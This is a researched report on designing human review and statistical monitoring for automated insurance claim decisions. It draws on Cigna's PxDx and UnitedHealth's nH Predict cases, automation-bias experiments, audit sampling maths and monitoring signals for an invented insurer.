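Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell faulty recommendations from sound ones. Response bias is how readily the reviewer objects at a given strength of evidence. In the standard model, each claim leaves an impression of some strength, and the reviewer objects when it exceeds a threshold c. Impressions from sound claims follow a normal curve centred on 0, and those from faulty claims follow the same curve centred on d′. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

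hit rate = 1 − Φ(c − d′)

false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(c)

The distance d′ measures sensitivity. At d′ = 0, the reviewer objects to faulty and sound claims equally often, whatever the threshold.

Suppose reviewers object to 5% of needless photograph requests and, by mistake, to 1% of sound claims. Their d′ is then about 0.68, which is low. In an audit of 2,000 claims, 20 of which include a needless request, they would correctly flag one and wrongly flag about 20.

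A manager might tell reviewers to be stricter. If they lower their threshold until they catch 20% of the needless requests, their false alarm rate rises to about 6.4%, and the audit yields four hits and about 126 false alarms. The manager might instead give them better evidence, such as a note on how rarely second photographs have changed a payment. If they then catch 20% while their false alarm rate stays at 1%, the audit yields four hits and about 20 false alarms. Both changes raise the override rate, but only the better evidence improves the reviewers' judgement.

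The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* favours a low threshold for software that checks pills, because a false alarm causes a minor disruption and a miss can lead to a dispensing error. In claims, a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time and may delay a sound payment, while a miss can leave a claimant unpaid. A reviewer with an hourly quota mostly notices the time it takes to object. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance.

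Reviewers also need a standard for what counts as a fault. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, retell a hiring example from Langer and colleagues. A developer promises that its software will select candidates from every group at no less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The software picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. An overseer can see that this misses the standard and still judge the process fair. There is some reason to do so, since picking one more woman would have closed the gap. Laux and Ruschemeier similarly argue that a single decision will rarely prove that an overseer has automation bias.

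An insurer could define a needless document request as one for something already in the file, or for something that could not change the payment. A reviewer can tell from a single claim whether the document was already in the file, but usually needs to know what happened in other claims to tell whether it could have changed the payment.

### What a 2% audit finds

Random audits avoid the blind spot of denial-only review because every claim has a chance of selection. They can still miss a pattern. Suppose 1,000 of Example Mutual's 100,000 claims contain the needless request, and auditors read a random 2%. Their 2,000 claims will include about 20 affected ones. If they recognise each with a probability of 5%, the expected number of flags is 20 × 0.05 = 1. The chance that they raise none is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. (The number of affected claims in the sample will vary, which raises the figure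 to about 37%.)

The table changes one condition at a time, then two together. In the targeted audits, all 1,000 affected claims are among the insurer's 10,000 water claims, and the auditors sample only from those 10,000.

| Audit | Affected claims drawn | Recognition rate | Expected flags | Chance of no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% at random | 20 | 5% | 1 | 36% |
| 1% at random | 10 | 5% | 0.5 | 60% |
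| 6% at random | 60 | 5% | 3 | 5% |
| 10% at random | 100 | 5% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 2% at random | 20 | 1% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 2% at random | 20 | 20% | 4 | 1% |
| 2,000 water claims | 200 | 5% | 10 | Under 0.1% |
| 2,000 water claims | 200 | 1% | 2 | 13% |
| 2,000 denials | 0 | Any | 0 | 100% |

Doubling the sample and doubling the recognition rate have the same effect on expected flags, but the larger sample takes another 500 hours to review at 15 minutes a claim. Targeting multiplies the expected flags by ten with no extra review time, provided the supervisor suspects the right kind of claim. If the affected claims are all water claims and the auditors read only storm claims, they find nothing. It is safer to split the sample. With 1,000 random claims and 1,000 water claims, the auditors draw about 110 affected claims and expect five or six flags. If the supervisor had targeted the wrong group,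 the random half would still give them a 40% chance of at least one flag.

The 5% is an assumption, and an insurer has to measure its own rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software testing, recommends measuring how often reviewers catch seeded faults without help, and an insurer could do the same with seeded test claims. An average can mislead if auditors differ. Suppose one auditor in ten would recognise half of the needless requests and the other nine would recognise none. The average is 5%, but if the insurer gives the whole audit to one auditor chosen at random, there is at least a 90% chance that no needless request is flagged.

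A clean audit is therefore weak evidence that the system is not repeating the practice. If reviewers sample 2% of claims and recognize the problem in 5% of the affected claims they see, an audit covering 3,000 affected claims would still produce no flags about one time in twenty. Repeating the audit helps. With 1,000 affected claims a year, three yearly audits would all come back clean only about 5% of the time, but by then the system would have sent the request to 3,000 people.

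### What happens to a lone flag

The 2% audit has about a 74% chance of producing no flags or only one. A single flag seems to call for one correction, so the auditor withdraws the request, someone pays the claimant, and the file records an error that staff have corrected.

Several things make that response likely. The flag arrives with about 20 false alarms, so the supervisor may have learned to expect little from such reports. If there are two genuine flags and five auditors share the work equally, the chance is 80% that the flags come from different people, neither of whom knows about the other. The raw count also looks tiny. One flag in 2,000 claims suggests 50 affected claims in the whole portfolio. But if auditors recognise only one in twenty, the estimate should be

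1 / (0.02 × 0.05) = 1,000

A single flag is weak evidence of how common a practice is, but it is reason enough to pull 50 similar claims and check them for it. That requires auditors to record the practice they objected to in searchable form, as well as the correction they made. A supervisor can find similar claims from a note such as "second photograph request, first set adequate," but not from "file corrected."

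### Errors that single-claim review does catch

The same audit is far better at catching plain errors. Suppose the system applies a $2,500 deductible to 1,000 claims when the policies specify $500. A reviewer can find the error by comparing two numbers in the same file. If auditors recognise 80% of such errors, a 2% audit produces 16 flags on average, and the chance of no flags is practically zero. A missed invoice, a wrong date of loss or an exclusion from an old version of the policy is similarly easy to catch, because the file contains the standard for judging it.

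A review before the decision takes effect also protects the individual patient. A doctor who reads the file today can approve the treatment, while a chart that reveals excessive denials six months later does little for a patient waiting for authorization. AlgoSoc lists improving accuracy and limiting the harm from bad outcomes among the roles people may play in human oversight. Both are good reasons to keep a reviewer for decisions that are hard to reverse.

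People can also notice things that no metric covers. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a research review, reports that human judgement can help find biased hiring outcomes that automated measures miss. A claims reviewer may spot an odd new phrase in several letters before anyone thinks to count it.

The general evidence on accuracy is less encouraging. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes promising cases in which oversight reduced risks, but reports that people struggle to tell accurate outputs from inaccurate ones and that their involvement tends to make AI-based decisions less accurate. If a system is right more often than its reviewers, some of their overrides will replace good decisions with bad ones. The article adds that human involvement can still help people understand and contest a decision, if the reviewer has the power to change it. For a homeowner disputing a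 decision about a damaged kitchen floor, a reviewer who can reopen the file and read the plumber's report may matter more than a small difference in average accuracy.

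## Setting up reviewers who can disagree with the system

A reviewer protects a claimant only by looking at the evidence, disagreeing with the system when it is wrong, and getting the decision changed. The best-known failures come from American health insurance, where a doctor often has to sign a denial. The evidence for these failures ranges from plaintiffs' allegations in lawsuits that no court has decided, to journalists' reports based on internal documents and interviews, to official investigators' findings from insurers' records.

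### Cigna's PxDx

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which Cigna used to reject claims for tests and treatments that patients had already received. Software checked whether the diagnosis on each claim was one for which Cigna accepted the procedure. If it wasn't, the claim went to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who signed the denials in batches. According to internal Cigna records, its doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied 121,000. Reviewing that many claims would take about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each, or about 20 years of full-time work at 20 minutes each.

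Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It declined to give details. It also said the reviews take place after treatment and so don't deny anyone care. The count of each doctor's denials comes from an internal spreadsheet, and former Cigna doctors told the journalists that its figures were denials.

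Former executives said an ordinary denial passed through a nurse and a doctor and could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna paid many cheap claims without looking at them. PxDx made denials cheap. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it estimated in a presentation that the change would lead it to deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million. In another document, the company estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

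PxDx shows weak review, because the doctors who signed the denials had no patient file in front of them and, by the reported figures, no time to open one. The software did not learn this practice from staff. A team at Cigna wrote the list, which reversed what the company had been doing. The litigation continues, and on October 30, 2026 plaintiffs asked a federal court in California to approve a class of 3 million members (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

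### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

Gilinsky and Marlow describe how discharge dates predicted by nH Predict, a tool built by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, became targets. The software compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and projects how many days of care the patient should need, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

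The newsletter also reports, from internal naviHealth documents, that the company's 2023 target was to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. The target may have applied to the average across many patients, in which case someone who let one patient stay two extra days would have had to cut nearly two days from other patients' stays. Either way, staff who disagreed with a prediction risked discipline if they acted on that disagreement.

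The lawsuit, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, dates from November 2023. Its lead plaintiff is the estate of a 91-year-old man whose insurer stopped paying for rehabilitation after about 19 days. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth relied on the algorithm while aware that it had "a 90% error rate", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. That figure is the alleged share of appealed denials that were reversed, and the plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and the other 9,980 denials would go untested.

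UnitedHealth denies the allegations. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on September 4, adds that the court has not certified a class and that certification would not be appropriate. Earlier in the year, the company argued that some of the plaintiffs' demands rested on the "faulty premise" that nH Predict is used to make coverage determinations. The magistrate judge left that question for later in the case.

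No court had ruled on it by late 2026. The surviving claims, for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, depend on plan documents in which UnitedHealth said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. According to the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026), on September 1 the magistrate judge let UnitedHealth add a defence and moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to October 14. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) identifies the defence as the federal filed rate doctrine, which restricts lawsuits that would in effect change a rate filed with a federal regulator. Under May's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the motion to certify a class is due on December 31, 2026, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. Those dates may have changed, because the magistrate judge asked both sides in September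 to propose extensions.

Even a full trial might leave open what the software had learned. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the magistrate judge told UnitedHealth to hand over:

- documents about the goals of nH Predict and whether its designers meant it to supplant physicians' decisions;
- records of how the company's AI Review Board oversaw it;
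- performance, pay and disciplinary records for the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on post-acute care, the care that follows a hospital stay.

UnitedHealth does not have to produce the data, rules, source code or medical guidelines behind nH Predict. The documents it does produce could therefore show that managers pressed staff to follow the predictions, but not where the predictions came from. Past stays may have been short partly because insurers stopped paying for them, and a model built on those stays would predict similarly short ones. This is an inference, and nobody has documented it for nH Predict.

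### What the appeals show

In June 2026, the inspector general of the federal health department (HHS OIG) published figures on a related kind of denial. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. The table lists its findings beside the figures from the lawsuit and the press.

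| Denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care ended with nH Predict | About 0.2% | About 90% | Alleged in the lawsuit |
| Nursing-facility admission, 19 insurers, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | Found by HHS OIG |
| The same, where naviHealth issued the denial | Not given | 97% | Found by HHS OIG |
| All Medicare Advantage prior authorization, 2023 | About 12% | More than 80% | Reported by HEALTH CARE un-covered |
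| PxDx | 5% expected | Not given | Cigna's estimate, reported by ProPublica |

If 18% of denials led to an appeal and 95% of those appeals succeeded, insurers reversed about 17% of all nursing-facility denials. An appeal can succeed because the doctor sends a missing record, so a reversal doesn't prove that the first reviewer was careless. But a 95% success rate is hard to explain by missing records alone, and the inspector general concluded that insurers had refused some patients care they needed.

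These findings don't confirm the allegation about nH Predict. They concern admission, while the lead plaintiff's complaint is about the end of a stay, and the inspector general's summary doesn't mention the tool. *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, from Becker's, reports that naviHealth denied 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% for inpatient rehabilitation facilities. UnitedHealth told the Minnesota court that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for either type of facility, and the magistrate judge accepted this when she decided which documents to order. If UnitedHealth's statement is correct, naviHealth's highest reported denial rates come from decisions made without the algorithm, and a supervisor who looked only at the software would miss them.

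### The Senate subcommittee's findings

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, all denied requests for post-acute care far more often than other requests. The report is based on more than 280,000 pages from the insurers. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating parts of the process.

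In early 2021, UnitedHealthcare tested an "auto authorization" model. According to committee minutes, staff handled cases faster and the share of adverse decisions rose. The committee attributed the increase to evidence against approval that the original review had missed, and tentatively approved the model a month later. This explanation may be right, since software can find evidence that a reviewer overlooked, but reviewers who defer to the software would also work faster and deny more claims. Having independent reviewers re-decide the additional denials could have distinguished between these explanations.

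The subcommittee found that Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after the company held training sessions that stressed the cost of such care and gave reviewers strategies for explaining denials. Humana had also changed its letter templates, and a lead medical director called some of the changes "important for denial purposes". The subcommittee did not establish how far Humana used automation to deny requests. Files from such a period would be risky training material for a claim system, but the subcommittee documented no system that had learned from them.

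The investigators were careful about cause, calling the data troubling whether the decisions came from predictive technology or human discretion. *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from Senator Blumenthal's office, later announced letters in which two senators demanded records from the same three insurers after the inspector general's reports.

### Experiments with biased and wrong advice

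The insurance cases can't show what reviewers would have decided without the software. Researchers can test this in experiments, where they control the advice and know when it is wrong.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose between job applicants for 16 occupations. Some participants saw recommendations from a simulated AI that favoured applicants of a particular race. People chose applicants of different races at equal rates without AI or with a neutral one, but with a biased AI they chose the group it favoured up to 90% of the time. Some were swayed even though they thought the recommendations were poor, so a reviewer's stated scepticism is a weak safeguard.

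For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a discriminatory AI. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. In later interviews and workshops, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness and asked for guidance on when to override the AI. Claims reviewers may face the same conflict, because their company also has an interest in the result.

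In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI and 11.3 percentage points lower with a deliberately biased model. Showing them an explanation of the model's output did not help significantly. An insurer that shows reasons beside each recommendation should therefore test whether the reasons improve decisions.

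Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomised 44 physicians who had taken a course on using AI. One group saw correct advice on six cases, while the other saw advice with deliberate errors in three of them. The second group's diagnostic score was 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the first, a difference of about 14 percentage points after adjustment. Part of the gap arose because the second group lacked correct help on three cases, not because the errors misled them. Still, medical expertise and AI training did not fully protect these doctors from the faulty advice.

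There seem to be no comparable experiments with claims staff. Adjusters see the same kind of file many times a day and know their employer's habits, which could make them better at spotting a bad recommendation or quicker to accept it. An insurer can use seeded test claims to find out how its own reviewers behave.

### A first judgement without the recommendation

Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026), which summarises an article by Mello and colleagues, lists time, expertise and incentives as things reviewers at insurers may lack. How the insurer designs the job partly determines all three, as well as the order in which reviewers see information.

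A reviewer who decides before seeing the recommendation can't be anchored by it. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this order in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. Deciding first therefore makes reviewers more independent, but they also reject some good advice. This tradeoff is often worthwhile for adverse decisions, because a second review can settle a disagreement before anyone writes to the claimant.

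Recording reviewers' first answers also lets the supervisor measure how often they defer to the system. Suppose the system recommends 1,000 denials, and reviewers who haven't seen the recommendations would pay 150 of those claims. After seeing the recommendations, they change their minds on 90, so they originally disagreed with 15% of the denials and gave way on most of those. Without the first answers, the supervisor would see only the final override rate of 6%, which would suggest that reviewers and software mostly agree. Independent re-adjudication of the 90 claims can show how often the reviewers were right to change their minds.

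If reviewers receive only the claims that the system recommends denying, they can infer its recommendation even when it is hidden from them. The Senate subcommittee raised a similar worry about software that can only approve requests, which insurers often present as the safe kind. It warned that nurses and doctors may still face pressure to rubber-stamp what the software recommends. They know that any request they receive is one the software didn't approve. Mixing in claims that the system would pay addresses this problem, though reviewers must then spend time on some claims that need no review.

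Having reviewers decide before they see the system's recommendation does not remove the habits they share with the staff it learned from. A former adjuster who has always asked for a second set of photographs will ask for one again, whether or not they have seen the recommendation.

### The full file, in the right order

Two former Cigna doctors said that the claims PxDx routed for denial lacked even basic information such as the patient's race and gender. Reviewers cannot make up for missing information with training or goodwill.

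The system may also lack information that matters to the decision. Mello and colleagues point out that tools for judging when a patient can leave a rehabilitation hospital rarely have data about support at home. A patient who lives with a healthy spouse and one who lives alone up three flights of stairs may get the same projected discharge date. The reviewer needs a way to learn about these differences, such as a call to the treating doctor or the family, and permission to spend time on it.

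Giving reviewers access to the full file doesn't ensure they read it if they see a summary first. A reviewer can read the key documents first and then use the summary as a check. The software can also list every document it did not cite, which makes omissions easier to spot. In the burst pipe claim, the plumber's report would appear on that list if the summary had ignored it. This approach takes more reading time. It also widens access to private information, so the insurer should log who opens which file.

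### Expertise and authority

Reviewers need to know the subject of a claim as well as how to review one. A cardiologist is poorly placed to judge a stay in rehabilitation, and a motor adjuster may know little about slow water leaks. Insurers can route files by subject, though specialists cost more and files that need a rare speciality may have to wait. The trials with physicians suggest that expertise should be a minimum requirement but not the main safeguard.

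Expert reviewers also need the authority to overrule the system. The central question in the *Lokken* case is whether doctors made the decisions or signed off on what the algorithm had already decided. An insurer can test its own process by comparing the steps needed to deny a claim with the steps needed to pay it. If a reviewer can confirm a denial with one click but needs a written justification and a manager's approval to pay, the process favours denial, regardless of the official policy. Letting reviewers reverse denials immediately will lead to some mistaken payments, which are hard to recover. Checking large reversals after payment limits these losses without delaying the claimant's money.

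### Pay and targets

Staff at naviHealth reportedly faced discipline for departing from the system's prediction, which is the most direct way to discourage disagreement. A speed target can also discourage it, even without mentioning the software. Cigna's medical directors reportedly received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases.

Suppose a reviewer must finish 24 claims in an eight-hour day, which allows 20 minutes each, and writing up an override takes another 20 minutes. A reviewer who overrides the system three times finishes 21 claims and misses the target by 12.5%, while a colleague who agrees with everything meets it. If pay or promotion depends on the target, reviewers will learn within a week that overriding the system hurts them. Counting the extra time as work removes the penalty, though it makes productivity more complicated to measure.

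Paying a bonus for each override would be a mistake too, because it rewards reviewers for disagreeing even when the system is right, such as when they reduce a fair offer. It is safer to judge reviewers on whether their decisions match an independent re-adjudication of the same claims, and to count wrongful denials and wrongful payments separately. Only a small sample of any one reviewer's decisions will be re-adjudicated, so the results suit coaching better than monthly bonuses.

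The Minnesota court ordered UnitedHealth to produce records on the coordinators' pay and evaluations going back to November 2017, before the company says it began using nH Predict. The court reasoned that a change in incentives when the tool was introduced could be relevant to the case. Supervisors can make the same comparison if they save the old targets and bonus rules whenever a new system arrives.

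### Reviewers from outside the unit

If a system learned from the water claims team, reviewers from that team are the least likely to find its practices strange. ProPublica's account of one PxDx denial shows how much the choice of reviewer can matter. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed when Cigna refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D test. Another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although his doctor had found one through the disputed test. An outside reviewer then read the medical record and judged the test necessary, and Cigna paid. The process took about seven months.

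A single case proves little about outside reviewers, and they have weaknesses. They may not know the policy wording or local repair prices, and they will raise more false alarms at first. They can also bring habits from another insurer. One compromise is to keep experienced staff on the daily queue and have people from another unit reread one denial in ten. When the two groups disagree, the reason is worth recording, because a supervisor needs to know if it is "we always ask for that."

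### A protected channel for staff

Staff often know about a bad practice long before it shows up in the data. A former Cigna executive who helped conceive PxDx said that he and others thought it might fall into a legal grey zone. They asked the legal department, which approved it. Two former Cigna doctors spoke to journalists only anonymously because they feared breaking confidentiality agreements. The public did not hear about the doubts inside the company until more than a decade after the system began.

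Internal reports should go to someone outside the claims department, and confidentiality agreements should state plainly that they don't cover these reports. Staff should be able to describe a practice without accusing a colleague, for instance by saying "the team always asks for a second invoice above $5,000". Adjusters whose old files trained the system are especially useful informants, but they have the most reason to stay silent because the practice they describe may be their own. It would help to offer them amnesty for past work done under instruction and to tell them what happened to their reports.

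Some of Humana's medical reviewers objected to letters that suggested hospice, which Medicare Advantage doesn't cover, as an alternative to a long-term acute care hospital. Medical directors removed the suggestion from the letters, but it remained in some training materials. With an automated claim system, someone would also have to check for the practice in the playbook, the document library and the training data.

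Some reports made through these channels will be mistaken or motivated by a grudge, and investigators can't easily question an anonymous source. No one seems to have measured how many obstructive practices the channels catch.

### The hours it takes

Example Mutual denies 8,000 claims a year. Reviewing them takes about 2,667 hours at 20 minutes each, but only 2 hours and 40 minutes at 1.2 seconds each. In both cases, the insurer could truthfully state that a person had approved every denial.

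The other design choices add to the larger figure. Under the table's assumptions, reviewers also see 2,000 claims the system would pay, spend three minutes on each of the 10,000 claims comparing their first answer with the system's recommendation, and override one denial in ten.

| Work | Calculation | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Reading every recommended denial | 8,000 × 20 minutes | 2,667 |
| Mixing in claims the system would pay | 2,000 × 20 minutes | 667 |
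| Comparing first answer with recommendation | 10,000 × 3 minutes | 500 |
| Writing up overrides | 800 × 20 minutes | 267 |
| Rereading by another unit | 800 × 20 minutes | 267 |
| Total | | About 4,370 |

This would take three reviewers, each spending 1,500 hours a year on files. At $80 an hour, the work would cost roughly $350,000, or $3.50 for each of the insurer's 100,000 claims. If doctors had to do all of it at $200 an hour, it would cost about $8.70 a claim. These rates are assumptions, and an insurer can substitute its own.

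Software can save some of those hours. Mello and colleagues report that Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 93% of prior authorization requests from 2019 to 2023, and they suggest automating the clear approvals so that people can concentrate on hard cases. UnitedHealthcare told its committee that another tool, "Machine Assisted Prior Authorization", cut review time by six to ten minutes per request. For 8,000 denials, that would save 800 to 1,333 hours. Whether the saving is safe depends on how reviewers used that time. Nothing is lost if they spent it hunting for a lab result, but they may have spent it reading the rest of the file.

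A log of review times helps to identify the worst cases, such as a denial approved in one second, which is too little time to read the claim file. A long review time is weaker evidence that the reviewer read the file. If supervisors impose a minimum of 20 minutes, a reviewer can open the file, answer email until the time has passed, and then approve the denial.

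## Watching the whole claims record for signs of obstruction

Supervisors can look for an obstructive practice by counting what happens across all claims, including those no reviewer opens. Mello and colleagues advise insurers monitoring AI tools to look beyond decision speed and approval and denial rates. At Example Mutual, the invented insurer, needless photograph requests would show up in the number of document requests, claimants' waiting times and the number of abandoned claims.

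### Ten signals and their innocent causes

Every signal in the table can move for reasons that have nothing to do with obstruction.

| Signal | How to compute it | What it may suggest | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated document requests | Claims with a second request ÷ all claims | Needless requests | Complicated losses or unreadable first replies |
| Slowest tenth of decision times | Average days from first notice to decision among the slowest 10% | Some claims left in a queue | A storm, or a wait for a police report |
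| Closure without payment | Claims closed with nothing paid ÷ all closed claims | Refusals that nobody records as denials | Losses below the deductible, duplicate claims |
| Abandoned claims | Claims closed after an unanswered request ÷ claims with a request | Claimants giving up | The claimant found the missing ring |
| Offers against settlements | First offer ÷ final settlement | Routine low offers, if well below 1 | Hidden damage that appeared during repairs |
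| Concentration of denial reasons | Sum of the squared shares of all reasons | One clause used as a catch-all | A flood that brings many claims under one exclusion |
| Complaints | Complaints per 1,000 claims | Poor treatment that other counts miss | Press coverage, an easier complaint form |
| Override rate by direction | Changes for the claimant, and changes against, each ÷ recommendations | A harsh system or harsh reviewers | A rule change that the software lacks |
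| Overturn rate | Reversed appeals ÷ decided appeals | Wrong first decisions | Records that arrive only on appeal |
| Resemblance to an adjuster or office | Average gap between the system's rates and the office's past rates | An inherited habit, if the gap is small | A sound rule that the office also followed |

Average decision times can hide delay. If 90 of 100 claims take five days and the time for the other ten doubles from 30 days to 60, the average rises only from 7.5 days to 10.5. Decision time has to be measured from first notice and include the time the insurer spends waiting for documents, or needless requests will make delays look shorter than they are. Claims that are still open have no decision time, so statistics on decided claims alone leave out the worst delays. Supervisors can avoid this by following all the claims that arrived in a given month until each one closes.

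The ratio of first offers to settlements has a similar flaw. Suppose an insurer first offers $7,500 on each of 100 claims that are worth $10,000 each. If 80 claimants accept and 20 hold out and get the full sum, the 80 accepted offers each have a ratio of 1.00 because the settlement equals the first offer. The average ratio is 0.95, although every first offer was 25% too low. The ratio therefore looks better when fewer claimants bargain, and someone has to reappraise a sample of accepted offers to find out what the claims were worth.

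Supervisors need to measure abandonment per claim as well as per request. If 30 claimants give up after 300 requests one year and 36 give up after 450 the next, the rate per request falls from 10% to 8%, but more people have lost their claims. A supervisor would learn more from calling 100 of the people who never replied and asking why than from either rate.

The sum of the squared shares of denial reasons rises as one reason comes to dominate. Five equally common reasons give 5 × 0.2² = 0.20, while one reason at 60% and four at 10% give 0.40. A change in the reason codes can also change the sum suddenly.

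Insurance Thought Leadership notes that guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, recommends keeping statistics on human overrides. These should separate overrides that favour the claimant from those that go against the claimant. A fall in either rate could mean that the system has improved or that reviewers have stopped checking its decisions.

Resemblance is the only one of the ten signals that suggests a source. In this invented example, each percentage is the share of claims that got a second document request. The office figures are from before the system was in use.

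| Kind of claim | Share of claims | System | North office | South office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 50% | 14% | 13% | 6% |
| Storm | 30% | 4% | 5% | 7% |
| Theft | 20% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

The weighted gap between the system and the north office is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 percentage points. For the south office it is 4.9 points. The system behaves more like the north office, which is a reason to examine that office's files in the training data. The similarity doesn't show that the office did anything wrong, since its water claims may have been harder. Individual adjusters are more difficult to compare because, among 40 adjusters with a few dozen water claims each, one or two will resemble the system by luck. A match should hold up in a second period of claims before anyone relies on it.

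### Comparing the system with independent handlers

A 9% rate of second document requests means little without a comparison. Suppose Example Mutual randomly assigns 5,000 claims to the system and 5,000 to independent handlers, who work from the original file, cannot see the system's recommendations and never belonged to the team it learned from. The system sends a second document request in 450 of its claims (9%), and the handlers send one in 300 of theirs (6%).

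To find out whether chance could explain the gap, pool the two groups to get an overall rate of 750/10,000, or 7.5%. The standard error measures how much the difference would typically vary by luck if both groups had the same underlying rate:

SE = √[0.075 × 0.925 × (1/5,000 + 1/5,000)] ≈ 0.0053

z = (0.09 − 0.06) / 0.0053 ≈ 5.7

The difference is about 5.7 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in ten million comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 2 to 4 percentage points, so if the other claims are similar, the system sends an extra request to between 2,000 and 4,000 claimants per 100,000 claims.

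The calculation rules out luck as the cause of the gap, but not a difference between the two groups' claims. Suppose claims had not been assigned at random, and both groups sent a second request in 12% of water claims and 4% of all others. If 3,125 of the system's claims were water claims, it would send 375 + 75 = 450 requests. If the independent handlers had only 1,250 water claims, they would send 150 + 150 = 300. The gap would still be 5.7 standard errors, even though both groups sent second requests at the same rate for each type of claim.

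Random assignment prevents this, apart from small chance imbalances. Where an insurer can't use it, supervisors can compare the two groups within each type of claim, such as water or storm, and then average the gaps using the same weights for both groups, but this adjusts only for differences that the database records. Independent handling is also expensive. Using 1,000 claims in each group would cost a fifth as much, and the same percentages would differ by about 2.5 standard errors, which is still informative.

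More requests can also be a sign of care, so the supervisor should count how often the second document changed the payment. If it changed the payment in 90 of the 300 claims where independent handlers requested one, and in 90 of the 450 where the system did, the 150 extra requests apparently achieved nothing. This test slightly understates the value of the system's requests, because a document can confirm a payment without changing it.

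The comparison also doesn't identify which 150 claimants got a needless request, which can matter in court. Bloomberg Law's *State Farm Wins Bid to Decertify Totaled Car Value Class Action* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court voted 10–7 in April to undo the certification of a class of owners of 90,000 wrecked cars, who had challenged how the insurer State Farm valued the cars. The majority held that a simple estimate of each owner's loss would deprive State Farm of its right to show that it had paid individual owners fair value. A pattern across claims is good evidence of how a system behaves, but it doesn't prove that any particular person was underpaid.

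### Why past staff decisions make a poor baseline

Most insurers already have a cheaper comparison: their own staff's handling of claims before they adopted the system. But this comparison can't reveal a harmful practice that the system learned from staff. If adjusters sent a second request in 9% of claims and the system now does the same, the comparison will show no difference.

The old figures are still useful alongside the independent ones:

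| System | Past staff | Independent handlers | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 6% | 6% | A new practice, perhaps from a target, a playbook or the vendor's data |
| 9% | 9% | 6% | A practice the system may have inherited |
| 9% | 9% | 9% | The claims need it, or the independent handlers share the habit |
| 6% | 9% | 6% | The system has dropped a staff habit |

The third row is the most difficult because handlers from another insurer may have learned the same trade customs. Resolving that case requires judging whether each document was needed.

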